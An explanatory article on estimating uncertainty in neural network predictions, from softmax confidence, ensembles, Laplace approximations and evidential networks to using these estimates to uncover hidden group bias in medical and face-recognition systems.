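# Estimating uncertainty in neural network predictions and using it to find hidden bias

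## What a single prediction leaves out

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that estimates how wrong a model's prediction may be. Most neural networks don't provide this estimate. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. During training, a program runs labelled examples through the function, measures how far each output is from the label, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. The weights then stay fixed, and the network computes an answer for each new input. Hospitals use neural networks to read scans, police forces to search for faces, and weather centres to forecast heat. An auditor examining one of these networks wants to know how far off a given answer might be and whether the errors fall more heavily on some people than on others, but the answer alone doesn't show either.

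### Labels, numbers and confidence

The two main tasks for neural networks are classification and regression. In classification, the output is one of a fixed list of classes, such as "diseased" or "healthy". In regression, it is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature. For both tasks, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) distinguishes point predictions from outputs that describe a whole probability distribution. A point prediction is a single output, such as a class or a number, without a statement of its likely error.

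A classifier does compute something richer on the way to its label. Its last layer produces a score z for each of the K classes, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The software then reports the class with the largest p. That p is the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Reporting only the label omits this confidence, which can matter a good deal. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe two eye scans, one with a 0.1% chance of retinal disease and one with a 30% chance. Both count as "probably healthy", but a doctor is unlikely to treat the two patients alike.

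Printing the network's confidence next to the label isn't enough, because that number may not match how often the network is right. Training pushes the weights towards correct answers and only partly discourages confident mistakes, so, as Rudner and Toner point out, an answer scored at 99.9% is not necessarily safer than one scored at 95%. Softmax also cannot express "none of the above". Given an image of a squashed bug, a network that reads handwritten digits still spreads a total probability of 1 over the ten digits.

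A regression network often gives no confidence score at all, not even an unreliable one. Developers commonly train such networks to minimise squared error, and the function that does this best is the average outcome for each input, f(x) = E[y | x]. That average may not be a sensible action. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes a car in the middle lane just before a road splits. About half of the recorded drivers steer left and half steer right, so the average steering angle points the car straight at the divider.

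A forecast of the average also underestimates extremes. The best single forecast for a fair die, by squared error, is 3.5, which is 2.5 too low whenever the die comes up six. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this argument about weather in *Beyond the record*. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that three AI systems which issue one number per place and time underestimated both how often records fell and by how much, with larger errors for records broken by wider margins. They interpreted this as a structural inability to go beyond past weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues argue that even a perfect forecast of the average would show the same pattern.

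Forecasts that keep the range of outcomes are the fairer test, and AI systems do well on them. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared systems that each issue many possible futures. Depending on how far ahead the forecast looked, 39% to 45% of the heat records of 2022 were hotter than every future from the leading physics-based system, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI system WeatherNext 2. Much of what had looked like a failure of the networks came from reducing each forecast to one number. The physics-based result also shows that a forecaster can issue fifty futures and still have too narrow a range.

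### How an average hides a group

The usual summary of a network's quality is itself a single number. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic network on 10,000 patients from two groups:

| Group | Patients | Accuracy | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 95% | 8,550 | 450 |
| B | 1,000 | 75% | 750 | 250 |
| All | 10,000 | 93% | 9,300 | 700 |

The model's overall accuracy of 93% hides a large gap between the two groups. Group B makes up a tenth of the patients but accounts for more than a third of the errors, and its error rate is five times that of group A. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model has improved. If a retrained version reached 96% accuracy in group A but fell to 70% in group B, overall accuracy would rise to 93.4%, and a developer who looked only at that number would release the new version.

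Confidence scores can hide the same gap. A network is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A network that gave every answer in the table 93% confidence would be perfectly calibrated over the 10,000 patients, but its confidence would be 18 percentage points too high for group B.

### Three things called bias

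Auditors, statisticians and engineers would all call something in these examples "bias", and they would often mean different things by it.

In statistics, bias is systematic error, which keeps the same direction when the model is retrained or the data resampled. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show it in a small simulation. They drew data from a known curve that oscillates increasingly fast towards one end of its range, with almost no noise at that end, and fitted a set of separately trained networks to it. Regularisation, which developers use in training to keep a network from fitting every data point, held the networks away from the true curve where it was hardest to learn. Retraining from new starting weights does not remove this error, because regularisation constrains every new network too.

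Group disparity is a difference between groups of people in how often, or in what way, a model errs. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested the accuracy and "demographic equitability" of the face-recognition software that police use to search the Police National Database. At a lower accuracy setting, the false-match rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects, according to a passage of the report quoted in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The rates for Asian and black subjects were therefore at least 100 times the rate for white subjects. Trained operators check the images that a search returns, so a false match does not immediately lead to a false accusation, but it does put an innocent person's face in front of an investigator. The gap is not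 inherent to face recognition, since the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on a different algorithm, chosen for a new national service, reports settings with high accuracy and no significant demographic variation.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The standard example is a hospital's mark on an X-ray. If one hospital sends sicker patients, a network can score well by detecting the mark. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists documented cases, including the site where a chest X-ray was taken, the maker of an MRI scanner, and the ink that surgeons draw on skin around a suspicious mole. It also describes earlier work by its authors in which networks that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from brain scans used cues to sex and race that no human could see in the images.

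One of these biases can produce another. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a gap in accuracy between men and women that earlier researchers had found in widely used chest X-ray datasets but could not explain. The analysis traced the gap to shortcuts based on chest drains in one task and heart monitor wires in another. Drains and wires were not equally common in the two sexes, which appears to have caused the gap.

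A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, among other things, so a drain on an image often means that a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Suppose a network catches 90% of sick patients who have a drain and 50% of those who do not, among both men and women. If 60% of sick men and 40% of sick women have drains, the network catches 74% of the men (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%) and 66% of the women. This 8-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how often men and women have drains, so removing every trace of sex from the images would not reduce it.

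Other disparities have nothing to do with shortcuts. *One Size Fits None* (2025), on medical prediction, notes that some groups are over- or underrepresented in the training data and that performance may differ as a result. Measurements can also be noisier for one group than another. A systematic error can also exist without any disparity, if it affects all groups equally. An auditor who finds group B at 75% therefore knows that something is wrong but still has to find the cause.

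### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where repeated readings differ slightly and taking more of them does not make each one less noisy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. It should be high where training examples are sparse, such as in a class with few examples, which is why Valdenegro-Toro lists unequal class sizes among its sources.

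For group B, the hospital's next step depends on this distinction. If the network does badly because the training data included only a few hundred of these patients, the hospital should collect data from more of them. If the blood test behind the prediction is unreliable in these patients, ten thousand more records of the same test will not help much, but a better test might.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is not fixed, however. A coin flip looks random but obeys mechanics, and Henning notes that someone who measured the throw could in principle predict the landing. The remaining uncertainty would then be about physics still to be learned. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count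 as either kind depending on the model and the features. Whether a network's errors in some group are "irreducible" therefore depends on which measurements are used.

Collecting more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Every training example has input 0, where the labels are coin flips. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no effect at input 0. A million more examples at input 0 would not reduce the uncertainty at input 1, but a single example at input 1 would remove it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would reduce. The example is artificial, but similar situations occur in practice. A clinic that no member of group B attends can collect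 records for years and learn little about group B.

### What one run of an epidemic model concealed

Relying on one output can cause problems with other kinds of models too. Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London developed CovidSim, a mechanistic model. Its programmers wrote rules for how a virus passes between people at home, at school and at work, and the computer applies them to a virtual population. The UK government relied partly on CovidSim when it moved towards suppressing the virus in March and April 2020.

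Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and colleagues published a formal uncertainty analysis of the model in February 2021. They counted 940 inputs. They chose 60 to study, with advice from the Imperial team, and 19 of these dominated the results, according to *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in Covid-19 pandemic simulations* (2021), a statement from CWI, the Dutch research institute where Edeling works. Nobody knew the exact values of these inputs, so the team gave each one a range of plausible values and ran the model 3,000 times per scenario, with a different combination each time.

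Imperial's report gave a single run with 8,700 deaths for one scenario, in which a package of closures, isolation, quarantine and distancing switched on and off with intensive-care admissions. The average over the team's runs was almost double that, and some unlikely but possible outcomes were five to six times as high (Highfield, 2026, *How Science Works*). Three inputs accounted for between half and two thirds of the variation, depending on the scenario: the time between infection and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before a suspected case starts to isolate. The published run was a valid output of the model, but it was near the lower edge of the band that held the middle 68% of outcomes, and a minister who saw only that run could not have known this.

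The analysis also found a second problem, which is more instructive for an audit. When the team plotted the UK's recorded deaths against the simulated range, the whole range was too low in this scenario. A scenario with weaker controls came closer but still did not fit the data well. The Imperial group had never presented its settings as a match for the following months, and the mismatch is probably partly due to the epidemic starting earlier than the model assumed. Varying the inputs showed how widely the runs could scatter around their average, but the team needed the recorded deaths to see that the average itself was off.

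Uncertainty is harder to estimate for neural networks than for physics-based programs. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, observe that a physics-based program typically has about five parameters, sometimes hundreds and occasionally a few thousand, each with a physical meaning. A network has many orders of magnitude more, and none has a meaning on its own. Nobody can give a plausible range for one weight among a million, as an epidemiologist can for the delay before isolation.

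Even with an estimate of the network's uncertainty for every patient in the table above, an auditor might not find the cause of group B's lower accuracy. The cause may be thin training data, a shortcut, or an error that every retrained version would repeat. Thin data should raise the uncertainty, but a shortcut may leave the network highly confident, and Jiménez and colleagues argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty leave out systematic error.

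## Estimating uncertainty by comparing versions of a network

Nobody can give a plausible range for a single weight, so researchers vary all of a network's weights at once and compare the resulting networks. If a network has a million weights and only a few thousand training examples, many settings of its weights fit the examples about equally well. These versions of the network give nearly the same output where the examples determine the answer, but their outputs can differ elsewhere, and researchers use the size of the difference to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

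Suppose the hospital from the earlier example trains five versions of its diagnostic network, each 93% accurate overall. For a typical patient in group A, the five versions might put the probability of disease at 88%, 89%, 90%, 91% and 92%. For a patient in group B with few similar cases in the training data, they might put it at 15%, 40%, 55%, 70% and 85%. A doctor with only one of the five networks would see only one of these numbers, with no sign that retraining could have changed the diagnosis.

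Bayesian statistics gives this idea a precise form. A developer starts with a prior, p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w that does not depend on the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data D to give the posterior, p(w | D), which puts more probability on weights that fit the data well. The prediction for an input x is an average over all possible weights, in proportion to their posterior probability:

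p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that sample weights from the posterior, comes closest, but it takes a lot of computation and is hard to scale, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. Developers mostly use one of four methods that need less computation: deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, variational networks or the Laplace approximation.

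### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains several networks of the same design on the same data and averages their outputs. Each network starts from different random weights and usually receives the examples in a different order. Five networks is a common number, and each additional one helps less. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the method in 2017, and researchers now use it as the standard for judging other methods.

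Its success is usually explained by picturing the loss, the number that training is meant to minimise, as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the weights. Fort and colleagues found that networks with different starting weights end up in different valleys, with high ground between them, so the members of an ensemble can solve the same task in different ways. The other three methods usually explore a single valley.

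Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one, and storing them takes five times as much space. A developer can train them at the same time on different machines, which saves time but not computation. Even with five networks, the uncertainty estimate is rough for any single patient. If the outputs of the possible networks follow a normal distribution, a variance calculated from five of them has a standard error of about 70% of the true variance.

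Nothing in the ensemble method forces its members to differ. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that ensemble disagreement involves no direct comparison between a new input and the training inputs. Members that reach very similar solutions give a narrow range of predictions even when those predictions are wrong. A developer therefore has to check that disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs.

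Some ensembles save computing resources by sharing most of their weights. In BatchEnsemble, every member uses the same large set of weights and rescales it with its own two short lists of numbers per layer, which takes very little extra computing resources. But Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members compute almost the same function. A snapshot ensemble saves several copies of a network during a single training run, but these copies typically stay in one valley of the loss landscape.

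### Three methods that need one training run

Monte Carlo dropout is based on dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step. This keeps the network from depending too heavily on particular combinations of units. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that leaving it on and running the same input through the network many times approximates the Bayesian average. Each pass uses a different random part of the network, and the spread of the outputs is the uncertainty estimate.

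The method needs no extra training, only repeated predictions. But the partial networks share their weights and give highly correlated outputs, so the spread of their predictions tends to be too small, particularly far from the training data. The spread also depends on the dropout rate. Lowering the rate to improve accuracy usually shrinks the uncertainty estimates too, and a rate of zero reduces them to zero.

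A variational network replaces each weight with a normal distribution. Training adjusts the mean and the spread of every weight, and each prediction uses a fresh random draw. If q(w) stands for all these distributions together, training minimises

(average loss on the data for weights drawn from q) + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

where the loss is summed over the training examples and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. The first term favours weights that fit the data, and the second discourages q from becoming narrower than the data justify. The balance between them can be delicate. The method doubles the number of adjustable constants, roughly doubles the cost of training, and needs several draws per prediction. The common version also treats the weights as independent of one another and settles around one solution, which makes it underestimate epistemic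 uncertainty.

The Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around the weights of an already trained network and sets its width in each direction from the curvature of the loss. The distribution is narrow where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply, because the data constrain the weights tightly in that direction, and wide where the loss hardly changes.

This method needs no retraining, but the curvature matrix has one entry for every pair of weights. For a million weights, that is a trillion entries, or about four terabytes at standard precision. Many developers therefore apply it only to the last layer, which ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers extract. Even the full version describes only the one valley of the loss that training reached, and assumes that this valley has a simple shape.

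### Separating noise from disagreement

Once a developer has several versions of a network, two standard formulas split their combined uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. In regression, each of the M versions outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m² for the input. With μ̄ as the average of the means, the total variance is

Var[y | x] = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)²

The first term is the average noise variance that the versions predict, and is the aleatoric part. The second is the variance between their means, and is the epistemic part. Suppose one network predicts a hospital stay of 4 days and another predicts 8 days, each with a variance of 1. The aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 5. If both had predicted 6 days with a variance of 5, the total would be the same but all of it would be aleatoric.

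The split depends on how well the networks learn to predict variance. The usual loss for this task gives less weight to examples with high predicted variance, so training can do little to improve the fit where it is worst. A group that the network fits badly could then be mistaken for one with noisy outcomes.

Classification uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p_k, the entropy in bits is H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit for a fair coin. With p̄ as the average of the members' outputs, the decomposition is

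H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members counts as aleatoric, and the remainder I, called the mutual information, counts as epistemic.

Take two members with outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit. Each member alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so 0.47 of the total is aleatoric and the remaining 0.53 is epistemic. The table adds two other pairs with the same average:

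| Outputs of the two members | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The members in the last row would give the patient opposite diagnoses, yet the formula attributes only 3% of the uncertainty to disagreement. Wimmer and colleagues criticised the measure in 2023 for this kind of behaviour. Some researchers instead average the distance between every pair of members' predictions, but the most common distance measure can become extremely large when one member gives a class almost no probability.

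The row with two outputs of (0.5, 0.5) can also mislead. Two networks that had learned nothing about a group might both output 50%, and the formula would count all of that uncertainty as aleatoric. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that the average entropy of the members includes any lack of knowledge that they share. A hospital that took the aleatoric figure literally might wrongly decide that more data from group B would not help.

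### How the four methods compare

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested all four methods on two standard collections of photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. One test withheld the most uncertain predictions first and averaged the accuracy of the rest over every possible share withheld. Another measured how often an image of an unfamiliar kind received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, where guessing would give 0.5. Higher is better in every column:

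| Method | Withholding errors, ImageNet | Unfamiliar images, ImageNet | Unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.928 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.780 | 0.894 |
| Variational network | 0.930 | 0.778 | 0.835 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.821 | 0.901 |

The deep ensemble was best or practically tied for best in each test. It was only slightly better at withholding errors, so a developer who only wants to find probable mistakes could do nearly as well with a single network's confidence. It helped more with unfamiliar images. The Laplace approximation matched it there on ImageNet but did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence about another. BatchEnsemble scored below the single network in all three columns, which fits the finding that its members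 are nearly identical. None of these tests compared groups of people.

### A Laplace approximation for larger networks

Edeling and Coveney, who had worked together on the CovidSim analysis, developed a Laplace approximation that avoids the enormous curvature matrix by keeping only a few directions. A direction here means a way of changing all the weights together in fixed proportions. Their posterior has the form

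π(w | D) ∝ exp(−β L(w)) p(w)

where L is the average loss per training example and the prior p(w) is a normal distribution with variance σ₀² for every weight. The constant β sets how strongly the data count relative to the prior.

The method first finds the d directions in which the loss curves most steeply around the trained weights. An algorithm called Lanczos can do this without ever storing the matrix, because it only needs the matrix's product with one vector at a time. In a direction with curvature λ_j, the posterior variance is

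σ_j² = 1 / (βλ_j + 1/σ₀²)

The program then takes random steps of this size along the chosen directions, adds them to the trained weights and runs the network with each new set of weights. The spread of the outputs gives an interval for each prediction. To choose d in the regression tests, Edeling and Coveney added one direction at a time until their 90% intervals contained the true answer for at least 90% of held-out examples.

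Most of their results depend on the choice of β. Standard Bayesian statistics sums the loss over all N training examples, which makes β equal to N/σ² in regression, where σ² is the noise variance. Edeling and Coveney also tried the average loss, which gives β = 1/σ². If λ_j, σ² and σ₀² all equal 1, the average-loss scaling gives a variance of 1/2 for any amount of data, while the standard scaling with 1,000 examples gives 1/1,001. The standard posterior becomes so narrow in the steepest directions that the method has to add many flatter directions to get wide enough intervals.

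A test on an artificial curve showed this effect. With 50 training points, the average-loss scaling needed 2 directions and the standard scaling needed 31. With 1,000 points, the average-loss scaling still needed 2, but the standard scaling needed 43. The standard scaling's average prediction also became visibly worse, because large steps in the flatter directions moved the weights too far from the trained solution.

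Edeling and Coveney then used real data on concrete strength, with 1,030 samples and eight measurements describing each mixture. Their network had about a million weights. With the average-loss scaling, 3 directions were enough for 90% coverage. The standard scaling reached only about 60% coverage with 50 directions, the most they allowed.

The reduction is large, but the evidence for the intervals is weaker. The 90% figure comes from the same 103 held-out samples used to choose the number of directions, so it is not an independent test. *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference* (Flynn, Jantre and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to the same data, with 16 directions and a network of about 10,000 weights. Its 95% intervals covered about 96% of separate test cases, but intervals from 16 randomly chosen directions covered 97%, with almost the same prediction error.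 Good coverage on the concrete data therefore doesn't show that a method has found the right directions.

The method could also miss uncertainty that matters when looking for bias. It keeps the steepest directions, in which the training data constrain the weights most, and discards the flat ones, in which the data constrain them little. Edeling and Coveney do this because there are so many flat directions that together they can make the intervals far too wide. But a change to the weights that hardly affects results on the training examples might still change the predictions for a group that is rare in those examples. The experiments did not test the method on unfamiliar groups.

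The average-loss scaling also changes what the interval means. On the artificial curve, the intervals hardly changed when the training set grew from 50 to 1,000 points, although epistemic uncertainty should normally fall with more data. Edeling and Coveney acknowledge that this narrowing is expected Bayesian behaviour and say that the two scalings define different posteriors. A hospital that used the average-loss scaling could not rely on interval width to tell whether new records from group B had helped.

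### What this implies for language models

The last experiment used REINVENT, a program that generates molecules. Its network, with about 1.6 million weights, is a small language model that writes a molecule as a string of characters, one token at a time. Edeling and Coveney generated 10,000 strings with each version and counted how many a chemistry program accepted as valid molecules:

| Directions | Trained weights only | Standard scaling | Average-loss scaling |
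|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,692 | 8,709 | 6,863 |
| 2 | 8,692 | 8,753 | 5,279 |
| 3 | 8,692 | 8,732 | 4,435 |

The average-loss scaling, which had worked well on concrete, nearly halved the number of valid molecules with 3 directions. The generator also wrote longer strings, and some of the valid ones were chemically implausible. The standard scaling barely changed the output. Neither result shows that the method can identify which molecules to trust. Edeling and Coveney describe the experiment as a study of sensitivity to changes in the weights, not a test of calibration.

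Small changes to a language model can do a lot of damage because it chooses each token based on the ones before. The training strings average about 47 tokens. If every token had the same independent chance of spoiling a string, the drop from 8,692 to 4,435 would correspond to a rise in that chance from about 0.3% to 1.7%. A chatbot's answer can be hundreds of tokens long, so anyone who treats disagreement between altered versions of a chatbot as uncertainty should first check that each version still writes sensible text.

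Edeling and Coveney leave fine-tuned language models to future work. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower task. LoRA, a popular way to do this, trains only small added matrices called adapters. Laplace-LoRA, which predates Edeling and Coveney's paper, puts a Laplace approximation over the adapter weights to correct overconfidence. Limiting the approximation to the adapters reduces computation, but all the versions still share one underlying model.

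Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement such sharing removes. They trained small language models that work on individual characters, and let some of them share the first part of their training before continuing separately. Their measure of disagreement was the improvement in loss from pooling the models' predictions. The share of this disagreement lost, compared with fully independent training, followed the approximate rule

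share lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Models that separated halfway through training lost about 63% of the disagreement, and models that separated with 10% of training left lost about 82%. When the models differed only in their LoRA adapters, disagreement was another two to four times lower than when all the weights continued training from the same point. A penalty that pushed the models apart increased disagreement, but mostly by making each model worse.

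Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between separately trained models also fell slowly with model size. Across several families of public language models and their own small ones, a tenfold increase in the number of weights cut disagreement by roughly 17% to 37%. The remaining avoidable error, which pooling does not remove, appeared to fall faster, so disagreement made up a growing share of the total avoidable error. The rate of this growth depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is. Whatever the rate, an auditor should avoid using one threshold of disagreement for models of very different sizes.

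Few organisations can train a large language model five times. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proposes estimating the large model's uncertainty from the disagreement among a group of much smaller "draft" models. Users who have no access to the weights can compare models from different developers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the meaning of answers from a few models of similar size and finds that disagreement between them reliably identifies confident wrong answers. In one example, two models each answered a factual question consistently, but gave different wrong answers, a problem that asking either model repeatedly would not have revealed.

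### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how much of the training an auditor can repeat:

| What is possible | Method | Cost relative to one ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Train several networks | Deep ensemble of about five | Five times the training and prediction |
| Train one new network | Dropout or a variational network | Normal training for dropout, about double for variational; repeated predictions for both |
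| Use an existing network's weights and training data | Laplace approximation | A curvature calculation, then often repeated predictions |
| Use an existing network that has dropout layers | Monte Carlo dropout | Repeated predictions |
| Fine-tune a large language model | Laplace-LoRA or several separately trained adapters | A small part of the original training |
| See only the answers | Comparison of different models | One or more queries per model |

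A deep ensemble is the safest choice when there is enough compute for it. With less compute, fewer independent networks may be better than more networks that share their early training. Five networks that separate halfway take as much compute to train as three independent ones (0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 3 runs), and the rule from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggests that they would keep little more than a third of the disagreement. If accuracy is the only aim, one larger network may be a better use of the compute. In most of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' comparisons at equal size or training compute, the larger single model predicted better than the ensemble, but a single model provides no disagreement to measure.

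For a network already in use, the Laplace approximation is a reasonable first attempt. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, offer an alternative that builds an ensemble after training. They replace the network with a simpler approximation that is linear in the weights and train many versions of it. They report that competing methods need several times as much computation to produce uncertainty estimates of comparable quality.

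Free software exists for all four methods. The probly package by Hofman and colleagues converts existing models from several programming frameworks, including PyTorch and scikit-learn, and can calculate both parts of the uncertainty. Torch-Uncertainty and Lightning UQ Box collect many methods, each for a single framework. The packages laplace-torch and laplax cover only the Laplace approximation, while bayesian-torch and BLiTZ supply layers for variational networks. Edeling and Coveney have published their own code as GLAS.

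## Estimating uncertainty from one network or language model

An auditor often has only one trained model, with no budget to train more and sometimes no access to its weights. A hospital that buys a diagnostic network, for example, may receive only a program that takes a scan and returns probabilities. The auditor can still examine those probabilities, compare each new input with the training data, or study the model's past errors.

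### Softmax confidence far from the training data

Softmax confidence is the estimate that takes the least extra computation, because every ordinary classifier already computes it from its scores z. Hofman and colleagues found in their comparison that it works fairly well on familiar inputs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports that modern networks are often better calibrated straight after training than the older ones that prompted much of the research on overconfidence. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant, can correct much of the remaining mismatch between confidence and accuracy on familiar data.

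Unfamiliar inputs are harder, and the softmax formula shows why. With two classes, it simplifies to

p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2)))

Softmax confidence depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a confidence of 73%, and so do scores of 102 and 101, so softmax discards any information in the overall size of the scores.

The difference between two scores also tends to grow with the input's distance from the training data. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative values and pass positive values through unchanged. In such a network, once the input has moved far enough along a straight line, each score changes at a constant rate. The difference then usually keeps growing, and the confidence approaches 1.

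Suppose a network diagnoses a disease from one blood measurement x, and has learned the difference z_1 − z_2 = 2(x − 5) from patients with values between 3 and 7. Its confidence in the disease is 88% at x = 6 and 98% at x = 7. At x = 15, far above any value in the training data, its confidence is 99.9999998%, even though such a value might come from another illness or a broken instrument. The confidence is this high because training has fixed the boundary between sick and healthy at 5, and softmax gives higher confidence the farther x is from that boundary.

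A developer can reduce this overconfidence without retraining the whole network. Kristiadi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a minimal Bayesian treatment of the last layer, such as a Laplace approximation, is enough to lower it.

### Learning the variance of a number

A regression network has no softmax, but a developer can add a second output, so that the network predicts a variance σ²(x) as well as a mean μ(x). The training data contain no labels for the variance. Instead, the loss comes from the formula for the normal distribution. For one example, leaving out a constant, it is

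L = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

A larger variance shrinks the second term, which contains the error, but raises the first. Suppose a network's prediction of a hospital stay is 3 days off. With a variance of 1, the loss is 4.5. With a variance of 9 it falls to 1.6, and with a variance of 100 it rises again to 2.3. The loss is lowest at a variance of 9, the square of the error. Over many similar patients, the best variance is the average squared error of the predictions, so the network can learn which patients have unpredictable stays without labels for this.

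This output estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Far from the training data, both it and the predicted mean are extrapolations, and it can be small where the mean is badly wrong. The average squared error also includes any error in the mean, so systematic error can be mistaken for noise.

The normal distribution is also an assumption. For the car approaching the split road, the loss would produce a wide variance, which is a useful warning, but the mean would point at the divider, making it the most probable direction in the forecast. A mixture density network outputs several normal distributions with a weight for each, so it can put one peak on each road.

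### Evidential networks

Softmax gives the same 50% for a fair coin and for a question the network has no information about. An evidential network can distinguish the two cases in a single run because it outputs a distribution over possible probabilities. For classification, this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number α_k for each class. These numbers behave roughly like counts of past cases. If S is their sum, the predicted probability of class k is α_k / S, and a larger S means less uncertainty about that probability.

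For example, the outputs (9, 1) and (900, 100) both predict a 90% chance of disease. The first corresponds to ten past cases and the second to a thousand, so the standard deviation of the probability is about 9 percentage points for the first and about 1 point for the second.

Alexander Amini and colleagues at MIT and Harvard developed a version for regression in 2020. Lab Manager's *A Neural Network Learns When It Should Not Be Trusted*, a reprinted MIT press release, describes the tests. The network estimated how far each pixel of a photograph was from the camera, and its uncertainty was high where its estimates were wrong. After training on indoor scenes, it gave high uncertainty for outdoor driving scenes. It also gave high uncertainty for images to which the team had added barely visible noise designed to mislead it.

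These results show that the uncertainty can rise in the right places, but not that its size is meaningful, and later work gives reasons to doubt that it is. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* lists three known weaknesses of evidential networks: they are sensitive to the regulariser (an extra term in the loss that controls how narrow the output distribution becomes), the scale of their evidence is hard to calibrate, and they tend to be overconfident far from the training data.

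The regulariser matters so much because each label gives only the correct class for one patient, which contains no information about the total S. If the loss is −log(α_y / S), where y is the correct class, the outputs (9, 1) and (900, 100) have the same loss on every example. Training can therefore settle on 90%, but it can't determine whether that figure should represent ten cases or a thousand. Another common loss averages the error over the whole Dirichlet distribution. For a given prediction, that loss always falls as S rises, however many similar patients the training set contains. The regulariser has to stop S from rising, so its strength, which the developer chooses, largely determines how much evidence the network's output indicates.

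The same problem arises in regression. The usual evidential network outputs a mean and three further numbers, ν, α and β. Its aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1), and its epistemic variance is the same quantity divided by ν. But its forecast for the outcome depends on ν and β only through the combination β(1 + ν)/ν. Two outputs with the same mean and α = 3 show what this permits:

| ν | β | β(1 + ν)/ν | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
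|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Both outputs make the same forecast and fit any dataset equally well, but one has five times the epistemic variance of the other. A hospital that saw low evidence for group B should therefore retrain the network with several regulariser strengths, if it can, and check whether group B's evidence is still low compared with other groups.

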